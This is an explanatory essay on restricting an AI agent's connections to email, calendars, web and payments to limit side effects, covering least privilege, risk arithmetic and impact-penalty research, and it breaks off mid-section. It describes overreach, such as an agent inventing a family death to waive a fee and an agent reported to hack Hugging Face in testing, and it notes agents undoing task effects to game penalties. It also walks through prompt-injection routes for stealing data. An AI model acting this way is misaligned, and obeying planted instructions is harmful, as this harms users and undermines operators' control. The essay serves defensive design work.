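# Limiting an AI agent's interactions with the outside world to reduce unintended side effects

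## What an external interface is and what is claimed about it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, not only by answering. When asked about restaurants, a chatbot replies with text, but an agent may book a table and pay the deposit. United Nations University observes that an agent can take a wrong action, not just give a wrong answer as a chatbot can. Developers connect agents to email, websites, shared files, payment systems and other agents, and a mistake can spread through any of these connections beyond the computer on which the agent runs.

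Saltzer's principle of least privilege, an old rule in computer security, is that a program should get only the access its job requires. A stronger claim about AI agents is that every added channel to the outside world multiplies unforeseen consequences, so an agent has its own reason to limit its interactions, even where its operators would allow more. Judging this claim requires deciding what counts as a channel and what counts as a consequence, both of which are less obvious than they seem.

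### Moving a dinner

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to move a company dinner for twenty people from one Thursday to the next. The agent has access to the company calendar, the manager's mailbox, the web and a payment card.

Brooker, in *Agent Safety is a Box*, defines an agent as something that runs models and tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A tool is a function the agent can call to read or change something, such as searching the mailbox, editing an event or charging the card. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public account of how its models should behave, describes this loop, in which the model writes a message addressed to a tool, the tool's response is added to the conversation, and the model runs again until it ends its turn. To reschedule the dinner, the agent might look up the event and the guest list, find the restaurant's confirmation in the mailbox, check on the restaurant's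 site that the new date is free, change the booking, pay a new deposit, move the calendar entry and write to the guests.

An external interface is any channel through which an agent can read or change something outside the space its operators set aside for the task. A shared calendar is an external interface, but a scratch file in the agent's own working folder is not. One interface may have several tools, such as a mailbox with separate tools for searching, sending and deleting.

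| Interface | What the agent reads | What it can change | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | date, guest list, clashes | the event | twenty other calendars, and the notices that the calendar service sends |
| Mailbox | the restaurant's confirmation, guests' replies | messages in the manager's name | anyone with an email address, and whatever they do after reading |
| Web | opening days, cancellation terms | the booking, through a form | any site that accepts a request |
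| Payment card | earlier charges | money | the restaurant, the bank, the company's accounts |

The agent's outward footprint is the interfaces it actually uses in a task and the changes it makes through them. It can carry out the same request with a much larger or smaller footprint. If it only finds a free date and drafts a message, leaving the manager to call the restaurant, it changes nothing outside its workspace.

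Programmers use "side effect" for anything a program does besides returning a result. In that sense, nearly everything useful an agent does is a side effect. Brooker uses the term this way, and so does OpenAI, whose list of side effects includes ticket purchases and sent emails as well as deleted files. To answer the question about interfaces, we need to define a side effect more narrowly, as a change that the agent causes and the task did not call for. The new booking is not a side effect under this definition. Side effects would include the calendar service automatically notifying an outside client whose address was still on the invitation, or the restaurant keeping the first deposit. An email can also reveal too much. In an example from OpenAI's October 2026 revision of the *Model Spec*, described in Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a user who has mentioned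 a pregnancy in another conversation wants to write to colleagues about changing restaurant. The model is supposed to refer only to dietary restrictions.

Some side effects are harmless, and some are helpful. The automatic notice, for example, may remind a guest who had forgotten the dinner. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, trace the harmful ones to an autonomous system's incomplete model of its environment, and they regard some incompleteness as inevitable. The agent that moved the calendar entry, for instance, had no information about the client. If some incompleteness is inevitable, better foresight will reduce such surprises but not eliminate them, which is a large part of the appeal of limiting the agent's contact with the outside world instead.

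### How many interfaces, how many in use, and how far they reach

Arguments about an agent's "access" tend to conflate the number of interfaces it has, the number it uses, and the reach of each. An interface's reach is everything the agent can affect through it, including anything beyond the first system it contacts. The dinner agent has four interfaces but may use only two to finish the job, and one of those, email, can reach almost anyone.

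The number of tools an agent has is a poor guide to its reach. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that developers have published for agents, gives the example of a tool that clicks a computer mouse. An agent with only that tool can perform a wide range of computer tasks, so it may reach further than an agent with a dozen narrow lookup tools. Limits on how a tool is used can also reduce an agent's reach without changing the number of tools. Brooker distinguishes between which tools an agent has and what it may do with them, and shows a rule that permits a refund tool only for amounts under 500. A spending cap on the dinner agent's card would work the same way.

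An agent can also act through people and other programs. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues point out in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper from the time of GPT-4, that an agent could send a permitted email to persuade the recipient to do something the agent's rules forbid. OpenAI counts delegation to a sub-agent as a side effect because the sub-agent may cause further side effects.

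An interface that an agent can reach but never calls can hardly cause an accident, but an attacker can still exploit it. When an agent has more interfaces than it uses, the number in use is therefore the better guide to accidents, and the number available is the better guide to exposure to attack. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested agents in a simulated world of nine apps in which the agent can reach every app and only the user's request marks which ones are in scope. Many office deployments probably look like that.

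Task length is also a confounder. Shavit and colleagues note that agents often need long sequences of correct actions, so rare errors compound. Long tasks tend to involve more interfaces as well as more steps, so a finding that agents fail more often on long tasks does not by itself show that the interfaces are the cause.

### Reading can also have effects

Some designs assume that an agent's footprint can be kept small by letting it read freely and restricting only what it writes. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) sorts tools into read, write and commit modes, with "commit" for effects that are irreversible or go beyond the caller's own scope. Read tools "have no side effects", and an agent may call them speculatively. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) uses four labels: pure, read, write and destructive. Listing emails is a read, and moving an event is a write, which someone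 can correct later. In a real company calendar, however, the agent can move the dinner back but cannot unsend the twenty messages notifying people of the change.

The web's own standards are more cautious about treating reading as free of side effects. A browser or an agent normally fetches a page with a GET request and submits a form with a POST request. An early text of the HTTP standard, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods*, classes GET as "safe" but says that nobody can ensure that the server produces no side effects in response. It adds that the user did not request those effects and so is not accountable for them. According to a textbook from O'Reilly, web developers decide in practice whether a safe request triggers an action. If the restaurant's confirmation email contains a cancellation link, an agent that opens the link to learn the cancellation terms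 may cancel the dinner.

Even a routine request can leave an entry in a log, and Rose, in a message to a web standards mailing list, thinks one could easily count that as a state-changing side effect. Some data services charge for each lookup. A request can also reveal information. OpenAI's list of side effects includes GET requests that contain sensitive user data, and the *Model Spec* gives the example of a web page that offers to check whether someone qualifies for a tax credit. To use it, the agent would have to open an address that contains the person's social security number and income, so just loading the page would give the site's owner that information.

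Reading also changes the agent's later behaviour. In prompt injection, someone places text in material the agent reads so that it follows that person's instructions instead of the user's. One of OpenAI's examples is an article of productivity tips that has a postscript with instructions to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward any matches to a stranger. The damage occurs only when the agent uses its email tool to send the data, so how dangerous the text is depends on what else the agent can do.

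Testing tools is safer than trusting their labels. *PowerDAG* (2026), a system for analysing electricity distribution grids, compares the state of its environment before and after each tool call and labels as "write" any tool that changed something. This exposes hidden effects if they happen immediately and in an environment the program can inspect. The dinner agent cannot inspect the restaurant's server, and the comparison would miss the client who rebooks a train three days later.

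### The claim in three strengths

The weakest version, the additive claim, is that each interface adds some risk. Write R(S) for the expected harm from side effects when an agent has the set of interfaces S. Adding an interface i changes the harm by

Δ = R(S ∪ {i}) − R(S),

and the additive claim is that Δ is positive. This sounds too obvious to dispute, but there are exceptions. *Small agents should know what their tools do* counts a run as safe only if the agent reads the relevant state before each write. An agent that could edit the company calendar without seeing it might put the dinner on top of the board meeting, and for that agent a read interface lowers the expected harm. At best, then, the additive claim is true of most interfaces.

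The multiplying claim is that Δ grows as S grows, meaning that a new interface is more dangerous the more interfaces the agent already has. The claim does not require the risks to multiply literally. An agent with only the mailbox can fall for a forged request for a second deposit, but it cannot pay. An agent with only the card can pay the wrong sum, but no stranger can send it a forged request. If the agent has both, the forgery can lead to a payment. This pair shows that the effect exists but not that it is typical, since many pairs, such as a calendar and a weather service, may have almost nothing to do with each other.

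The restraint claim is that the risk from external interfaces gives the agent itself a reason to hold back, beyond any limits its operators set. Those limits might include a sandbox (an environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it) or an allowlist (a list of the only destinations or actions permitted). The restraint claim does not follow from the multiplying claim, because one can believe that interfaces multiply risk and conclude that operators should do all the limiting. Brooker comes close to this view. He wants a strict, deterministic layer of control outside the agent, and he considers steering and careful prompting useful but insufficient for safety. He works on agents at Amazon Web Services, and his post presents the company's product as that layer. The restraint claim also does not depend on the multiplying claim, since someone who thinks that risks merely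 add up could still want an agent to use interfaces sparingly.

Developers have already written versions of the restraint claim into their guidance. Shavit and colleagues suggest that, by default, an agent should lean towards the least disruptive actions that still achieve its goal. In its 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI calls for a scope of work that will "minimize breadth and access needed", compares this to least privilege, and instructs the model to keep side effects down even within that scope. The revision of October 29, 2026 made control of side effects a user-level principle, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports. It was previously a root-level principle, which no user could override, and thezvi regrets the change in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI also concedes that its current models do not yet fully reflect the document, according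 to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, so the document is much weaker evidence of how OpenAI's agents behave than of what OpenAI wants from them.

### Accident, attack and overreach

An agent can do unwanted things outside its workspace through accident, attack or overreach. In an accident, it tries to do the task but makes a mistake, such as moving a different dinner with a similar name. In an attack, an outsider steers it, as with the forged deposit request. In overreach, it deliberately goes past a limit because the limit blocks its goal. Clubic relays an example from the revised *Model Spec* in which a user tells the model to get a 150-dollar airline change fee waived by any means, and customer service explains that only bereaved travellers qualify. A model that invented a death in the family would be overreaching. The OpenAI agent that hacked the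 company Hugging Face during testing in 2026 is a far more serious case.

Published lists use different categories. Shavit and colleagues distinguish failures, vulnerabilities and abuse, where abuse means using the agent for harmful purposes, so the harm is intended and not a side effect. The 2026 *Model Spec* puts failures that originate with the model under a single heading, while thezvi prefers to separate mistaken goals from errors of execution. Some such separation is essential to the claim about interfaces. Accident rates reflect ordinary tasks, while an attacker looks for the worst combination of interfaces, so a long record without accidents is little evidence of safety from attacks. And an agent that will break its operators' rules to reach a goal can hardly be relied on to keep a self-imposed rule of restraint. Self-restraint looks most promising against accidents and least promising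 against overreach.

In Lia and Dipta's experiment, the most damaging hazard differed between weaker and stronger models. They took tasks that a model had passed in an undisturbed simulation and added one hazard at a time, across 16 models. For the weaker models, the most damaging hazard was a write that failed without reporting whether it had gone through, which made them fail 34% of those tasks. For the strongest group, it was an instruction from a third party with no authority over the task, which made them fail 55%. The second hazard does not fit neatly under accident or attack, because a colleague who replies "make it Wednesday instead" may mean no harm. Still, anyone who had studied only failed writes in weak models would have misjudged what threatens strong ones. The experiment tells us less about overreach, because its test for writing to an out-of-scope app plants text that names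 the app, and a model that writes there may only be following the suggestion.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Counting arguments can show how quickly the possible interactions between interfaces grow, but not how many of them do harm. Formal work studies impact measures, which are formulas that penalise an agent according to how much it has changed the world. Arbital's *Low impact* describes the hope behind this work, that "have fewer side effects" has a simple core that a system can learn. Such work can prove results about idealised agents, which may or may not resemble real ones. Fault records of engineered systems supply real frequencies, though for components that do not choose their own actions. A controlled experiment is the best test of the multiplying claim because it can vary the interfaces while holding the task fixed, but it usually takes place in a simulation, where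 no real people are affected. Usage data and incident reports cover real events, but reporting is patchy and there is seldom a comparison group. None of this evidence is enough to establish the restraint claim, which also depends on what operators can enforce without the agent's help and on what users lose when an agent does less.

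## What counting and probability show

Suppose that each interface an agent uses in a task has a probability p of causing an unintended effect. Suppose also that the interfaces are independent, so trouble with one makes trouble with another neither more nor less likely. A run with n interfaces is clean only if all of them behave, which happens with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one unintended effect is therefore

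1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 1%, the probability is 4.9% for five interfaces, 9.6% for ten and 39.5% for fifty. Adding the individual risks would give 5%, 10% and 50%, which is nearly right for a few interfaces but too high for many. The fifty-first interface raises the probability by only 0.6 percentage points, because something else has already gone wrong in about two runs out of five.

Reliability engineers use the same formula for components in series, where the whole system fails if any part does. They multiply the parts' reliabilities, so a system of fifty parts that each work 99% of the time works 60.5% of the time. Some of the talk of multiplying risk may come from this formula, but the formula multiplies chances of success. The system's chance of failure is never more than the sum of its parts' chances of failure.

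Independence is a doubtful assumption for an agent, because one misunderstanding can spoil several actions. If an agent moving the company dinner has misread the date, it will put the wrong date in the calendar, the booking and the email to the guests. But dependence doesn't support the multiplying claim either. If each of n interfaces has probability p of causing an unintended effect, the expected number of effects is np whether or not the failures are related, and the probability of at least one can never exceed np. If ten interfaces each failed 1% of the time and always failed together, something would go wrong in 1% of runs, compared with 9.6% if they failed independently, but all ten would fail at once. That could be worse than ten scattered faults, since a guest who checked the email against the calendar would find the same wrong date in both.

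An interface can also fail each time the agent uses it, so the exponent should be the number of uses. If the agent calls two interfaces twenty-five times each, the total risk is 39.5%, the same as if it calls fifty interfaces once each.

### Pairs of interfaces

The multiplying claim is true only if interfaces affect one another. Ten interfaces form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, by the formula n(n − 1)/2. Suppose each pair has a 0.1% chance of going wrong in a way that neither interface would alone. The chance of at least one such failure is 4.4% with ten interfaces and 17.3% with twenty, so doubling the interfaces roughly quadruples the risk.

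Call the failure rate of a pair q, and count every failure as one unit of harm. An agent that already has n interfaces then gets, with the next one, an additional expected harm of

Δ = p + nq.

With p at 1% and q at 0.1%, the second interface adds 1.1%, the eleventh adds 2% and the fifty-first adds 6%. The multiplying claim holds for these values. But we can't determine q by counting pairs, and if it were a hundred times smaller, the fifty-first interface would add only 1.05% and an operator could ignore the interactions.

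Counting possible pairs also does not show how many of them interact. In ordinary software, programmers decide which components exchange data. If each component exchanges data with at most four others, the number of interacting pairs grows only in proportion to the number of components. But an agent's tools all return their responses to the same conversation, so anything the agent reads through one interface can influence what it writes through any other. For example, an agent with access to a calendar and a weather service may cancel a meeting because of a storm warning, even if the two services are otherwise unconnected.

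Some pairs of subsystems fail even though each part follows a sensible rule. *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, a set of lecture slides, describes Eudora, an email program that displayed messages with the web browser's own code, which trusted scripts from the local disk but not from the internet. Eudora stored incoming email on the local disk, so a script emailed by a stranger ran as trusted. The slides advise checking each pair of subsystems and possibly each subset, so the work for n subsystems grows at least as n^2 and perhaps as 2^n. Twenty subsystems have 190 pairs and about a million subsets. These figures measure the effort of checking, though, and most of the subsets may be harmless.

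### Harms that need one interface of each kind

Some harms are possible only when several conditions are met. To steal data through prompt injection, an attacker needs private data that the agent can read, a place to plant instructions and a way to get the data out. An agent with three sources of private data, four sources of text that strangers can write and two channels for sending has 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 routes for a theft. Adding a third sending channel raises the total to 36. Removing all the sending channels reduces it to zero, however much the agent can read.

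The number of routes does multiply, but the probability of a theft need not grow as fast. If each route independently gave an attacker a 5% chance, the first sending channel would raise the probability of a theft from zero to 46%, the second to 71% and the third to 84%. Real routes are probably far from independent, since an instruction that fools the model through one channel may well fool it through the next. In that case the first channel accounts for even more of the danger. Going from three channels to two therefore reduces the risk much less than going from one to none.

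Willison (2025) named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. He argues that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three ingredients, because language models follow instructions in whatever they read and cannot reliably tell where those instructions came from. Vendors promptly fixed almost all the attacks he had collected, usually by blocking the agent's means of sending data out. They cannot do this for users who combine tools from different suppliers, so he tells those users to avoid the combination entirely.

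One interface can supply all three kinds of access in the trifecta, and an operator who counts interfaces would count it only once. A mailbox holds private messages, accepts mail from anyone and sends mail to anyone. Willison's example is a connector to GitHub, a site where programmers store code. An agent using it could read private code, read public issues that an attacker might have filed, and publish changes.

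Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of the following properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all of them should not run without supervision, such as human approval. Meta gives the example of an email assistant that receives a spam message with instructions to forward the user's inbox. The developer could prevent the theft by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, by keeping sensitive data away from it, or by having a person check any draft addressed to an untrusted recipient. An email assistant without access to sensitive data could do little, and Meta's example of that option is a bot in a test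 environment.

Meta's rule covers more than theft, since changing state includes deleting a file or making a payment. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed this because his trifecta covers only stolen data. He then added a correction saying that untrusted input combined with the power to change state can do harm without any private data. A stranger's message might lead the dinner agent to cancel the booking through the restaurant's public form. Four sources of strangers' text and two ways to change things create eight routes for that kind of harm, and removing private data closes none of them. Meta also warns that its rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes. A mistake can do harm through a single interface, so accidents mostly follow the additive formula.

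*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes giving an agent a limited budget for access and charging it more as it gets closer to a forbidden combination. Under Meta's rule, having one of the properties multiplies the price by 1.5, having two multiplies it by 3, and no budget is large enough for the third. A combination then always costs at least as much as its parts. These prices express a policy, and the paper supports them only with an illustrative simulation, so they are not evidence that real risk grows this way.

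Parkinson and colleagues make a more persuasive case for counting every property a session has ever had, because what an agent has read stays in its context after its access ends. Meta would let an agent browse the web and then open internal systems, provided it permanently loses outside communication in between. Parkinson and colleagues' rule would forbid this, although the sequence seems safe against data theft if the agent really cannot regain outside communication.

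Removing one ingredient entirely can mean losing useful features. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outbound requests, restricts browsing to cached pages, and turns off agent mode. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, likes the setting because its restrictions are deterministic and do not rely on another AI that an attacker could subvert. He thinks the ability to send data out is generally the easiest ingredient to remove. OpenAI does not promise that the setting eliminates the risk. Injected text can still reach the model and distort its answers, and data might still leak through enabled apps or "unforeseen combinations of capabilities".

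The alternative is to train and monitor the model so that it resists planted instructions, which lowers an attack's chance of success on each route but doesn't remove any routes. Anthropic commissioned a test in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against its recent models, and Willison wants more independent confirmation. Even if the result is accurate, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4%, at 95% confidence, assuming the 720 trials were independent. The attacks came from only 72 scenarios, so they may not have been independent, and the upper bound could be as high as 4%. At a 0.4% success rate, an attacker making 500 independent attempts would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

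### How far one effect spreads

An unintended effect can trigger others. A guest who receives the wrong date may rebook a train, and a colleague may then move a meeting to suit the guest. Suppose that each effect triggers m further effects on average, and that each of those does the same. The expected total from one initial effect is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

if m is below 1. This gives 2 effects when m is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If m is 1 or more, the sum has no finite bound. In a real office something would eventually stop the spread, because someone notices or there is nobody left to misinform.

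One interface can therefore cause more effects on average than fifty others. If each interface has a 1% chance per run of causing an initial effect, fifty interfaces whose effects go no further cause an average of 0.5 effects per run. A single interface causes an average of one if every effect in its chain leads to 0.99 more on average (m = 0.99).

Small differences matter a great deal near the threshold. Suppose a mistaken message goes to a list of twenty people, and each of them has a 4% chance of forwarding it to another list of twenty. Then m is 0.8, and the expected total is five mailings. If the chance is 6%, which few operators could distinguish from 4% in advance, m is 1.2 and the expected number of mailings grows with every round.

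A new interface can also create a feedback loop. Suppose each calendar change sends two automatic messages, and an agent that reads the mailbox responds to 40% of them by changing the calendar again. Each change then leads to 0.8 further changes on average, so one mistaken change results in an average of five calendar changes and ten messages. Without access to the mailbox, the agent would have caused one change and two messages. If it responded to half of the messages, the average would have no finite bound. This example is probably the strongest support for the multiplying claim, since the mailbox is dangerous here only because the agent can also edit the calendar.

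The value of m depends mostly on what lies behind an interface, which the agent often cannot see. Delaying a message, or saving it as a draft for a person to send, lowers m because someone can stop the first effect before it causes a second. Both measures leave the number of interfaces unchanged.

### What an auditor can check

One reason for least privilege does not depend on how often things fail. Saltzer (1974), in *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics*, set out the rule for Multics, an early computer system that many users shared. He wrote that the rule was meant to minimize potential interactions among privileged programs, so that one could become confident that improper uses of privilege do not occur. There would also be fewer programs to audit if someone suspected a misuse.

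Saltzer's *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics* (1973), an informal working note that credits the principle to David J. Edwards of the National Security Agency, says that even potential unnecessary interconnections should be impossible. Potential interconnections matter because they add to what an auditor must check. Multics kept its command processor outside the most privileged part of the system, so an auditor who wanted to certify the traffic controller, a component inside that part, did not have to check whether the command processor might write to the controller's main table. But the auditor did have to inspect every program inside that part that used pointers, which could reach any data there, even if the program had never touched the table.

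Agents often have far more access than they need. In an example from Parkinson and colleagues, a coding assistant needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues of one GitHub repository, but a common kind of access token gives it about 40 tools, including 16 that can write. This raises the number of possible pairs of tools from one to about 780. Very few of those pairs may ever cause trouble, but anyone who wants to rule it out has to consider every pair or find an argument that covers them all.

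Saltzer described the benefit differently in a 1975 tutorial written with Michael Schroeder, pages of which Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *CSE 127*. In the tutorial, the principle "primarily" limits the damage from an accident or error, and reducing interactions makes improper uses "less likely to occur". This claim is about frequency, whereas the 1974 paper's was about confidence. The two can differ because, according to the tutorial, normal use seldom includes attempts to use an improper access path, so a flaw can go unnoticed for a long time.

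In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that it is undecidable in general whether a given user or program could ever acquire a given right, such as permission to read a file, meaning that no algorithm answers the question correctly for every system in their model. The model is a table of who has which rights over what, together with commands that change the table. For restricted systems, there are algorithms that answer the question correctly.

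One such restriction limits each command to a single operation. *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model Revisited*, another set of slides, explains that this helps because a command that creates a user or file cannot also assign rights. All new users and files are therefore alike, and the checker needs to add at most one user. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found a mistake in the 1976 proof about how hard this restricted problem is to compute. O'Reilly's *Foundational Results* mentions a different system, also presented in 1976, by Jones, Lipton and Snyder. The time needed to check it grows only in proportion to its size.

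The difficulty of checking for leaks comes from the power to create new things and pass on rights. If nobody can create anything, the table has finitely many possible states, and a checker could in principle go through them all. So an agent with fifty fixed lookup tools may be easier to check than an agent with one tool that creates sub-agents and shares folders with them. The theorem does not imply that rights leak often, or more often when there are more interfaces.

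*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) extends the audit from one agent's permissions to what several agents could do together. Parisel draws an arrow from agent A to agent B if A can write something that B can read, or if the two can communicate directly. Their permissions must also lie far enough apart in the organisation, with extra weight for sensitive resources. Each agent's "effective autonomy" includes the actions of every agent it can reach along the arrows. In Parisel's invented company, one agent writes to a financial rate feed and a queue, and another reads the queue and a key for signing software. The shared queue connects finance with engineering, which a review of either agent's permissions alone could miss.

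This is a useful correction to any count that treats agents separately, and it is easy to compute. With ten agents and twenty actions each, the program compares at most 36,000 pairs of actions. The undecidability result does not apply because the theory analyses a snapshot in which permissions do not change, which is a serious limitation for agents that can grant access. Parisel says that the arrows represent possible influence and are not evidence that data flows along them. The organisation chooses the threshold for "far enough apart", so the theory does not estimate how much harm an extra interface causes.

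### Separation and slack

Operators can reduce the number of interactions without giving up any interfaces by dividing the interfaces among several agents. One agent with twenty interfaces has 190 pairs of interfaces. Four agents with five interfaces each have 40 pairs in total, if nothing passes between the agents. Usually something does pass between them, as in Parisel's shared queue, so the other 150 pairs can still fail. If those pairs fail a tenth as often as the rest, at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the chance of at least one pair failure is 5.4%, compared with 17.3% for the single agent.

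Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, described systems like this as nearly decomposable. Interactions are strong within each part but only weak between parts, so people can mostly understand one part at a time. This weakens the argument from counting pairs, because most pairs hardly matter in such a system, even though their number still grows with the square of the number of interfaces. An agent that keeps everything in one context lacks that structure unless its operators split the work.

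The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that two properties make a technology prone to unforeseen accidents. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways operators do not expect and cannot readily see. Tight coupling means that one event follows another with little chance to intervene. Perrow considered the combination especially dangerous because operators have to understand an unfamiliar failure while it is spreading.

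Interactive complexity corresponds roughly to how many pairs can fail and how often they do, and tight coupling corresponds roughly to m. Suppose an agent pays invoices within seconds of receiving them by email. Holding the payments overnight for an accountant to review would give the system far more slack without changing the agent's interfaces. Neither property has a natural unit, and after an accident people may be tempted to conclude that the system had a lot of both.

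### When another interface makes an agent safer

An extra connection can make a system more reliable, which is why engineers add backups. Suppose a channel fails to carry out a wanted action 1% of the time and carries out an unwanted action 1% of the time. If the operator adds a second, independent channel with the same error rates, the combined error rates depend on how the operator combines the two.

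| Arrangement | Wanted action fails | Unwanted action happens |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% |
| Backup: either channel can act | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Confirmation: both channels must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |

A backup helps when the danger is that something does not happen. If an agent arranging a dinner notifies guests of a change by both email and calendar, a guest misses the change only if both notices fail. But the agent then has two ways to notify the wrong person. Requiring confirmation makes unwanted actions less likely, so it is the better model for preventing side effects. If the agent may charge the card only after the manager approves the payment in a separate app, the approval channel is an additional interface, yet it lowers the expected harm. This contradicts both the claim that each new interface adds to the expected harm and the claim that each one multiplies it.

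Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial recommends this arrangement, which it calls separation of privilege. A mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key, because different people or programs can be responsible for each key, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to unlock it. Their examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and the launch of nuclear weapons.

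The 0.01% figure assumes that the two channels err independently. If a tenth of each channel's errors have a shared cause, both err together about 0.11% of the time, eleven times as often. An agent that checks its own work by reading the calendar and the mailbox may have the same misunderstanding both times. Human approval is more independent, but people can approve without looking. In an Anthropic study reported by Willison, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command, though Anthropic was arguing for automatic checks. Reviewers like these would reduce a 1% rate of unwanted actions only to about 0.86%.

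Redundancy is also less reliable against attackers than against faulty materials. The Economist argued that AI developers should imitate Victorian engineers, who overbuilt because they could not trust their iron. Willison agrees with much of this but rejects it for security, because an attacker will keep looking until they find the 1% of cases that get through. A confirmation step therefore needs to be one the attacker cannot influence, not just another check that usually works.

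The design of the confirmation channel matters for the same reason. If the agent asks for approval by email and reads the answer in a mailbox that strangers can write to, a forged reply can approve a forged request. If the manager presses a button that can only send yes or no, the channel gives the agent no private data, no text from strangers and no way to send data out. The agent with 24 routes for a theft still has 24, but each now also requires the manager to press yes.

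## What formal work on low-impact agents shows

Limiting an agent's interfaces limits its effects only indirectly. Researchers have also tried to limit the effects directly, by using an impact measure to score them and subtracting that score from the agent's reward. If this worked, the dinner agent could keep its mailbox and payment card without affecting anything the task did not require it to.

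The simplest proposal is to describe the world as a long list of variables, such as the date of each event and the balance of each account, and penalize the agent for each one it affects. Arbital explains that this fails because every action slightly affects every variable. Even a twitch of the thumb exerts a minute gravitational pull on atoms across the galaxy. All actions therefore get the same maximum penalty, which has no effect on the agent's choice. Testing might not reveal the problem, because an agent with a crude model of the world traces only a few consequences of each action. The penalty then differs between actions and seems to work, but it would stop working once the agent had a more accurate model.

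One proposed fix is to measure only coarse features of the world. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, review a proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein to track billions of them, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. But large changes are not always important. In an example that Naiff and Goel take from Armstrong, an AI works out that its actions will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced. So somebody has to specify which changes matter, which the researchers had hoped to avoid.

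### Reward, baseline and deviation

Most later proposals have the form that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write as

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}).

Here r is the reward for the task when the agent takes action a_t in state s_t. The penalty d measures how far the resulting state s_{t+1} deviates from a baseline state s′_{t+1}, and β is the weight on the penalty. The weight is meant to be small enough that the reward for making an omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but large enough that saving a few seconds by walking through a vase does not outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

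There are three common baselines:

| Baseline | What the agent's world is compared with | Main bad incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the world when the agent started | stopping changes that others make |
| Inaction | the world as it would be if the agent had never acted | undoing the task's own effects |
| Stepwise inaction | the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | no credit for repairing earlier damage |

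Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the first two problems with gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. In one, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent with the starting-state baseline can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt. A dinner agent with this baseline might stop guests from accepting the new invitation, because each acceptance changes the calendar.

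In another gridworld, the agent is rewarded for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the inaction baseline, and the agent is penalized for it at every step. The agent scores highest by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. The dinner agent might likewise move the dinner, collect its reward and move it back.

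*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline to remove this incentive. The agent is penalized once for each action, at the time it acts, and gains nothing by reversing the action later. To catch delayed effects, a simulation runs two versions of the world forward, one where the agent has just acted and one where it hasn't, with the agent doing nothing from then on. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase breaks a few steps later in only the first version, and the agent is penalized immediately.

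### Measuring how much is lost

One way to measure deviation is by whether the agent could still return to the baseline state. Let R(x; y) be how easily an agent in state x can reach state y. In the simplest version, R is the highest probability of ever reaching y, so it is 1 if the agent can certainly get there and 0 if it cannot. The unreachability penalty for current state s_t and baseline state s′_t is then 1 − R(s_t; s′_t). This penalty treats every irreversible change alike, so it is no larger for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one.

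Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all states:

d_RR(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) Σ_{s ∈ S} max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0),

where S is the set of states and |S| is their number. A state adds to the penalty if the agent could have reached it more easily from the baseline. If the agent can now reach it more easily, it adds nothing.

A small puzzle, modelled on one that Krakovna and colleagues used, shows the difference. The agent can push the box but not pull it.

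| free | agent | wall | wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | box | free | free |
| wall | free | free | goal |

The shortest route takes four moves: the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays forever, and walks to the goal. The other route takes six moves, because the agent walks round to the left and pushes the box to the right. The agent can later push the box back, but the box then blocks the way to the top-left squares, so the agent can never restore the exact starting position. Both routes therefore get the maximum unreachability penalty of 1.

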